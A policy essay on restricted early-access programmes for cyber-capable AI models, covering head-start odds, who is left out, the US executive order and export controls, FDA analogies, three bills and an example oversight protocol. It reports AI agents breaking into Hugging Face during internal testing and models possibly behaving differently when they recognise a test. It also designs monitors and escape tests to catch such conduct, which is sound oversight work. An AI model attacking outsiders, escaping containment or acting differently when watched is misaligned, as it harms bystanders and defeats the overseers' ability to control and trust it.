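The public launch did not completely end the head start, because attackers would still need to get round Fable 5's safeguards against cyberattacks or find another model. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) estimates the lag for freely downloadable models. If that lag applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight model would match it in October or November 2026.

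Commey gives a condition for a useful head start: defenders must put their protection in place before attackers get a substitute and before the public release. If the times that defenders and attackers need are random, with a constant chance of success each day, the probability of meeting the condition is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where 1/μ is the average time defenders need, 1/λ is the average time attackers need and τ is the length of the restricted stage. The table assumes that attackers need six and a half months on average, in line with Epoch AI's estimate.

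| Average time to protect a system | Restricted stage | Chance that defenders finish in time |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 63 days | 44% |
| 90 days | 168 days | 64% |
| 14 days | 63 days | 93% |

The 168 days come from *The Oracle's Gambit*, which puts the best head start at about that length. The number is a rough guess because it relies on a panel of language models' estimates of how capable each side would be. In this example, faster repair helps much more than a longer restricted stage. Two weeks for repair is optimistic, since it covers only writing a fix for a serious open-source flaw, and users still have to install it.

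The formula is pessimistic in treating the public release as the end of the head start even if the released version has safeguards, but optimistic in leaving out the possibility of a participant leaking the model. The Discord group got into Mythos Preview on the day it was announced, so defenders would have had no head start against attackers with that kind of access.

### Who is left out?

Glasswing has about 200 member organisations, but Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced cyber tools. Those without access can still benefit from the programme. For example, a dentist's office that runs Windows gets Microsoft's fixes through ordinary updates, without using Mythos.

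The benefit does not reach software that no partner maintains or scans. A small manufacturer may depend on a program that a contractor wrote ten years ago, and may not know whom to ask to fix it. Better fixes from Microsoft will not help the firm much if attackers can get in through that program. The firm may also be slow to install the updates that do exist.

Such firms may have been safe mainly because attackers were busy with other targets. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that there are more flaws than attackers have had the capacity to exploit, so they have concentrated on the targets most likely to pay. If AI cuts the cost of an attack to a few dollars of computing, a small firm that was not worth a criminal's time may become worth attacking. Early access could make this worse if attackers who find large companies harder to break into turn to smaller ones.

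Some of the benefit did spread to companies outside the programme. Independent researchers who look for flaws in companies' software in return for rewards did not have Mythos, and they faced new competition from the security teams of companies that did. Mosk found that after the launch, researchers who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' software reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese companies' software. But these researchers mostly go where there is a reward or public credit, so they are unlikely to examine the manufacturer's old program.

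Anthropic scans volunteer maintainers' code for free, but the maintainers may receive more reports than they can handle and be left with a list of known, unrepaired flaws. Access to the model is less useful to them than money or help with repairs.

Chinese and Russian firms cannot join at all, which affects people in other countries who use their products. Mosk notes that most of the exploited flaws in Chinese products are in devices such as routers and cameras, which criminals take over in large numbers. If the devices are not repaired, criminals can also use them to attack people who have never owned one.

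A developer could help some of these groups without giving them the model. For example, it could let a trusted security firm use the model to test a town's water system, and pay the firm to stay until the repairs are finished. The next section covers who should decide which groups come first.

### Would a head start work in biology?

The case for a head start is weaker in biology, because people are much harder to protect than software. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) explains that sharing information about software flaws has usually favoured defenders because fixes are fairly easy to make, normally remove the flaw completely and reach users through automatic updates. Glasswing shows that even software fixes can fall far behind. Vaccines take longer still, because researchers have to design them, test them on people and manufacture them, and then persuade each person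 to take them. The first Covid-19 vaccines were exceptionally fast but still took almost a year, longer than the six or seven months that Epoch AI estimates for cybersecurity.

Defenders in biology also have less use for the dangerous capability itself than defenders in cybersecurity. A bank needs a model that can find software flaws, as an attacker does. A public health agency that wants better ventilation, masks or early warning of outbreaks does not need a model that can design a more infectious virus. Vaccine developers may need some of the same knowledge as an attacker, but they cannot prepare a vaccine for every pathogen that somebody might invent.

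*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* notes that building a biological weapon requires a laboratory, while somebody can launch a cyberattack from a laptop. An attacker who gets a biology model still has to do the physical work, which could give defenders more time than the gap between the two sides' models alone would. But a pathogen may already be spreading by the time anyone notices, whereas a software company can repair a flaw after an attack and stop others from using it.

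Early access in biology therefore makes most sense for tools that mainly help defenders, such as those OpenAI supports through its biodefence programme. A developer that wants to give selected laboratories a model that could help create a pandemic pathogen would need to show what protection the laboratories could build with it, and how that protection would reach everyone else before the capability did.

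## Who should choose the participants and set the rules?

Developers chose most of the participants in the early-access programmes of 2026. The US government became involved in June, first through an executive order and then by restricting three models. No company or government has yet given the job to an independent body like the boards that review medical research.

### The developer, the government or an independent body

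A developer knows its model better than anyone else and can end a participant's access at once, but it also has money at stake. Amazon, for example, invests in Anthropic, supplies much of its computing power and was a launch partner in Project Glasswing. Amazon probably deserved its place, since many companies run software on its cloud, but outsiders cannot compare it with the organisations that Anthropic left out. A developer may also prefer large customers to the small water companies and volunteer maintainers that need more help.

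A government has intelligence about attackers that no company can get, and it can enforce its decisions. It also answers to voters, many of whom are bystanders. But officials can favour friends and punish critics, and some agencies want the model for their own use. Unlike the FDA, which has no such use for the drugs it reviews, the National Security Agency (NSA) could use a model that finds zero-days both to protect American systems and to break into foreign ones.

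An independent body has no commercial interest in the model and no intelligence agencies that could use it. Its main weakness is that it has only the power a law or contract gives it. It could also neglect bystanders, as American ethics boards often do.

In medicine, the company, the FDA and an ethics board all have a say in expanded access. The FDA's emergency procedure shows that review by several parties does not have to take long.

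### Executive Order 14409 and its trusted partners

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with three steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether its model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, using a classified test of what the model can do in cybersecurity.
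2. If the model is covered, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government together select those partners, who get early access in order to strengthen critical infrastructure.

The order also aims to help organisations that early access tends to leave out. It directs CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, to make tools, including covered models where appropriate, available to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. A new clearinghouse is meant to coordinate searches for flaws and decide which repairs come first. Because so many of the flaws Mythos found remain unrepaired, the clearinghouse could matter more to bystanders than which partners are chosen.

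J. Benton Heath pointed out in Just Security, an online forum on national security law, that the order never defines a trusted partner. It also doesn't specify how long early access lasts, when everybody else may have the model, or what happens to the government's own access after 30 days. A company the government turns down has little recourse, because the order creates no rights enforceable in court.

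The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models. Events soon cast doubt on that.

### The restrictions of June 2026

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The controls barred foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using the models. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign nationals, so it took both models offline for everyone.

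Two weeks later OpenAI was ready to launch GPT-5.6 Sol. The company judged that the model did not cross OpenAI's risk threshold, but at the government's request it first released the model to about 20 customers. ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reports that the administration had approved them. OpenAI's announcement was vaguer. It described partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean that officials chose the customers or only that they saw a list. OpenAI complied but said this kind of process should not "become the long-term default".

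The administration allowed a broad launch on 8 July, 12 days after the preview began, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an analysis by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. Fable 5 also returned after some weeks, with safeguards that sent more requests to weaker models.

These restrictions probably did not prevent much harm. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of the research on Fable and found only risks that other public models, including Chinese ones, also pose. If he is right, the government kept defenders from using Fable while attackers could use a substitute. Officials may have had classified evidence that Stamos could not see, but they published none.

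The restriction on GPT-5.6 Sol also failed to address the danger from internal testing. Within a week of the government's approval, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test that included the model. As METR had warned, a review at release comes too late to prevent that kind of harm.

### The framework that nobody published

CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that the administration had finished the framework by 3 August, roughly on schedule, but the official who confirmed this gave no details of its contents. The framework was still secret in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said that outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with other governments. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* said trusted-partner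 status might be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America".

Companies that want to become trusted partners therefore don't know what they have to prove. A hospital that applies to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program can at least look up which documents it needs. If the government rejects the same hospital as a trusted partner, it cannot tell whether its security was too weak, its software was not important enough, or somebody made a mistake.

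Another problem is that the NSA's director both sets the threshold for a covered model and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves nobody with the right expertise to catch errors. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers, though many depend on the Defense Department, which also contains the NSA. Officials would still make the final decision. The standards agency NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does.

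Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving a new model to the Republican National Committee but not the Democratic National Committee before an election, or delaying one company's model while approving a rival's. Neither is known to have happened. But before the administration restricted Anthropic's models, it had a bitter dispute with the company, and the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a national security risk after it raised concerns about military uses of AI. Even if the export controls had a sound technical basis, Anthropic had reason to wonder whether a friendlier company would have faced them.

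The critics come from across the political spectrum. In *What Should Be Done* (2026), the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that generally favours new technology, agrees with the Center for American Progress that the voluntary programme had become compulsory approval in practice. Their best evidence is that OpenAI wanted to launch a model that its own rules allowed, but held it back two weeks after seeing what happened to Anthropic.

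### In defence of the order

The government has good reason to classify the tasks in the test. Developers who knew the exact tasks could train a model to fail them, and a published list might show attackers what American agencies fear most. Neither reason justifies hiding the criteria for choosing which hospitals or banks take part.

The order also had the advantage of speed. Congress had passed no law on frontier models when Mythos appeared, and the order gave agencies a process within months. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, credits the order with creating the basic structure of a workable system, and objects mainly that participation is voluntary. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to grant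 a temporary power to do this, subject to disclosure and court review.

The government has since turned to self-regulation as well. In late September six companies signed an accord that *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In October a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told AI companies to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

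The accord gained deadlines in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December. They are to have minimum standards for technical controls in place by 31 January 2027, and by then they also aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. That committee is part of the company's own board of directors, so it would not be an ethics board in the medical sense. The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

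Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that self-regulation can be effective if companies work with the government and others. External auditors would be better than companies checking themselves, but a developer that hires an auditor can also end the contract. None of the published deadlines concerns who gets early access.

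### Should there be an FDA for AI?

The proposal to regulate AI like drugs predates Mythos. In May 2023 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked a US Senate committee for a safety review like the FDA's before companies deploy AI widely.

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard who wrote a history of the FDA, examined the idea with Carson Ezell in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a system in which a company must run required experiments and then get a government licence that depends on the results. They find four places where a simple copy would fit frontier AI badly:

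- **The product is hard to define.** A drug is a particular substance at a particular dose, but people can give a model new tools or train it further after approval.
- **Nobody can put probabilities on some of the harms.** A drug trial estimates how often side effects occur, while regulators may not even know what kinds of damage an AI model could do.
- **Risks can spread.** One person's use of a model may endanger many others.
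- **Many companies share the work.** One may train the model, another host it and a third build the product that people use.

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility that approval could work. Regulators could learn from milder rules first, and better tests would remove some of the difficulties. Carpenter's earlier history of the FDA also explains why approval is attractive. Because the agency can keep a drug off the market, companies run expensive trials they might otherwise skip.

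It is easier to define what is being approved in early access than in general release. A regulator could approve one version of a model, with a fixed set of tools, for use by 50 named organisations on their own code, and require a new application if any of these changed. But risk that spreads beyond the participants is just as serious in early access.

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of large technology companies, makes a more favourable case in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024). It also emphasises control over market entry, which requires the company to show that its product is safe. AI Now does not want to copy the FDA wholesale, and thinks the agency's methods suit some parts of the AI industry better than others.

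American drug law requires evidence that a drug is both safe and effective. A similar rule for early access would require the developer to show that participants repair software faster. Mosk's comparison of Glasswing firms with other companies is a start, but it came months after the launch.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes an FDA for AI. It expects such an agency to fall under the industry's influence, make political decisions and leave companies uncertain about the law. It considers the danger of retaliation particularly high because AI models can produce political speech. A US approval law might also face a First Amendment challenge, though courts would probably uphold the law if it were carefully designed.

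Yet Cato considers the summer 2026 arrangement worse in some respects than a formal agency. The FDA must decide on technical grounds and follow an established procedure. Anthropic had to negotiate privately to get the export controls lifted, and Cato found no report of an expert evaluation behind the controls. Cato therefore wants Congress to write clear rules that apply only to significant risks and limit what officials can do.

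Cato and AI Now disagree about whether the government should have a veto. But if officials are going to block models, Cato's own argument supports requiring them to publish a standard, give reasons and accept appeals. This process would take time. A new drug usually takes years to reach patients, while an open-weight model may match a restricted one in six or seven months. An agency as slow as the FDA would approve models only after attackers already had the same capabilities.

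### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three proposals that would replace the informal system with law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

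| Proposal | Who tests the model | What it would change |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards; the least prescriptive of the three |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | A licence before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft by Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards, tests before internal use as well as release, and liability for a model's unintended actions against outsiders |

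The SAFE AI Act would do the most for bystanders. Its tests before internal use come closest to addressing the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, and its liability rule would help a company in Hugging Face's position recover its losses. But most of its provisions would take effect only after 18 months, nearly three times as long as open-weight models currently lag in cybersecurity, though the Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately.

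The FRONTIER Act concentrates on catastrophes. Its original July text (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) uses California's legal threshold for catastrophic risk, which is more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Harm on that scale matters most, but if the people running a programme wait for it, they will learn nothing from smaller failures, such as the Discord group's access to Mythos Preview.

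Hashim and colleagues mention no rule in the three bills for choosing early users or for giving bystanders a part in the decision. The bills would settle who can stop a release, but the restricted stage would still need separate rules.

### An example protocol: entry and the board

Suppose a developer has a new model that can find and exploit software flaws on its own. The following protocol shows how the developer could run an early access programme modelled on medical ones. The numbers are illustrative, and a real board would adjust them to the model.

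An organisation would have to show five things to get in:

- It maintains or protects software whose failure would harm many people.
- It has tried a public model with safeguards and found it inadequate.
- It has enough staff to repair what the restricted model finds.
- It meets published security rules, including a limit on how many people can log in.
- The people who will use the model have passed a short test on what it might do wrong.

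The requirement for repair staff would exclude many small utilities, so a security firm could apply on their behalf and stay until the repairs were finished. A hospital under attack could start using the model at once if the developer agreed, and the developer would notify the board within five working days, as a doctor does after emergency use of an unapproved drug.

The board would have nine members, with no current ties to the developer or the participants. Six would be experts in areas such as security and statistics. The other three would represent bystanders. They might be an administrator from a small hospital, a volunteer who maintains open-source software and somebody from a consumer group outside the United States. The developer would pay for the board through a fixed fee but could not choose its members. Until Congress creates a regulator, NIST could appoint the members for fixed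 terms, though a determined administration might still influence the appointments.

Widening access would need five of the nine votes, including at least two from the bystanders' representatives, so that the experts could not outvote them every time. This would make it harder for the board to ignore people outside the programme, but the representatives' votes would not amount to consent from everybody at risk, for the reasons van de Poel gave against representative groups.

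### Widening in stages

The board would publish the conditions for each stage before the programme starts, so that a developer under commercial pressure could not relax them later.

| Stage | Who uses the model | Conditions for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed tests | Independent testers, on isolated copies of consenting firms' networks | No escape in 3,000 runs; monitors catch all of 50 staged attempts at misuse |
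| First users | 20 organisations, on their own code | No unauthorised action against an outsider in 30,000 tasks; most serious flaws repaired |
| Wider defence | 200 organisations, including firms working for small utilities | Completed trials of how much the public version would help attackers; safeguards strengthened if necessary |
| General release | The public, with safeguards; approved users keep the extra functions | – |

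The staged attempts help the developer estimate what share of incidents it misses. If testers secretly imitate dishonest participants 50 times and the monitors catch every attempt, they could still miss up to about 6% of similar attempts (3/50, by the rule of three).

The board can use the same rule to decide how large the next stage should be. If the first users complete 30,000 tasks without an unauthorised attack, the true rate could still be 1 in 10,000. At that rate, a next stage of 300,000 tasks would be expected to produce 30 attacks on outsiders. If that is too many, the board could allow 60,000 tasks first, which would reduce the expected number to six, and then review the results. These calculations assume that tasks are independent and that the model behaves the same way in later stages. The second assumption is doubtful after sealed tests, because the model may have recognised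 that it was being tested.

Stages can also differ in what the model may do. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, proposes promoting access to a capability, managing access, or denying it by default, depending on how dangerous the capability is. Under the example protocol, thousands of defenders could quickly get access to malware analysis, while the ability to attack live power grids might never be available outside the narrowest tier. Anthropic's three tiers already work roughly like this.

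To preserve the defenders' head start, the board would have to decide within ten days of receiving the evidence.

### When to stop

Some events should affect only one participant. If an employee misuses the model, the developer should suspend that organisation and let the others continue. The whole programme should pause if:

- the model attacks an outsider without instructions;
- somebody without approval gets access and the developer cannot explain how within 24 hours;
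- monitoring fails for more than a few hours.

The developer could pause the programme at any time on its own authority, but only the board could restart it.

These rules would sometimes disrupt participants' work. The Discord group's access to Mythos Preview would probably have triggered the second rule on 21 April, when Bloomberg reported it. About 50 organisations would then have lost access to the model because of a group that did no known damage. A pause would still have been sensible, since Anthropic could not yet know who else had used the same route. Participants could have spent the time repairing flaws they had already found.

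The board also needs a rule for ending restrictions that no longer help. If an open-weight model matched the restricted model's capabilities, the board would have 30 days to decide whether vetting still protected anybody. It might keep controls on only the most dangerous functions.

Participants would report incidents to the developer immediately, and the developer would pass serious ones to the board within seven days. The broad definition of an adverse event suggested earlier would apply, so a failed attack would count.

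### Paying outsiders who get hurt

American vaccine law offers a useful precedent for compensation, including for bystanders. Under it, a programme compensates people injured by vaccines without requiring them to prove negligence. A tax on each dose, set at 75 cents for each disease the dose prevents, funds the programme. The law also covers people who never had the vaccine but caught polio from someone who had received the oral version, which contains a live virus.

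A developer could similarly put part of its income from restricted access into a fund. The fund would pay the victim of an attack if the records showed that a participant, a thief or the model itself had used the programme's access in the attack. The board would search the records, because a small company cannot find out alone which model an attacker used. If the developer or a participant had deleted the records too early, the fund would pay unless whoever deleted them could show that the model was not involved.

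Such a fund could cover the losses from ordinary break-ins but not from a catastrophe. If a programme earned $200 million and contributed 5%, the fund would have $10 million, or 1% of the losses from a $1 billion attack. The developer would need insurance for larger losses, and a government might have to cover the most extreme ones. If an insurer refused to cover the programme at any reasonable price, the board would also learn something useful about the risk.

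### Medical precedents and current AI practice

Most parts of the protocol have a medical precedent, but today's AI programmes have few of them in full.

| Part of the protocol | Medical precedent | Does an AI programme have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Need, and no adequate alternative | Expanded access | Partly: companies ask about defensive work, but describe no check on whether a public model would do |
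| Registration and account security | iPLEDGE, which registers doctors, pharmacies and patients | Yes, at Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Test of understanding | Zika trial | None announced |
| Independent board | Ethics boards and data monitoring committees | No; the closest is the US government's part in reviewing Anthropic's top tier |
| Bystanders' representatives | Only partial: American ethics boards need a non-scientist and a member from outside the institution | No |
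| Written conditions for widening | Larger groups in the British Covid-19 trial after a safety review | Partly: companies widen access in steps but publish few conditions |
| Stopping rules | Safety boards; FDA holds on trials | Partly: developers can suspend access, but publish no triggers for pausing a whole programme |
| Incident reports | Seven- and 15-day reports to the FDA | Partly: OpenAI requires participants to report misuse immediately |
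| Compensation for outsiders | Vaccine injury programme, for polio caught from a vaccinated person | None announced |

Some of the missing parts may exist in Glasswing's secret agreements, though bystanders can hardly claim compensation under a contract they have never seen.

A developer could adopt nearly all of this without a new law by writing the board's powers into its contracts and publishing them. The main obstacle is competition, because a developer that waits for a board may lose customers to a rival that does not, and may give up part of the defenders' head start if the rival's model reaches attackers first. Congress could remove that disadvantage by applying the same rules to every American developer, but it could not bind a foreign laboratory that publishes its model's weights.
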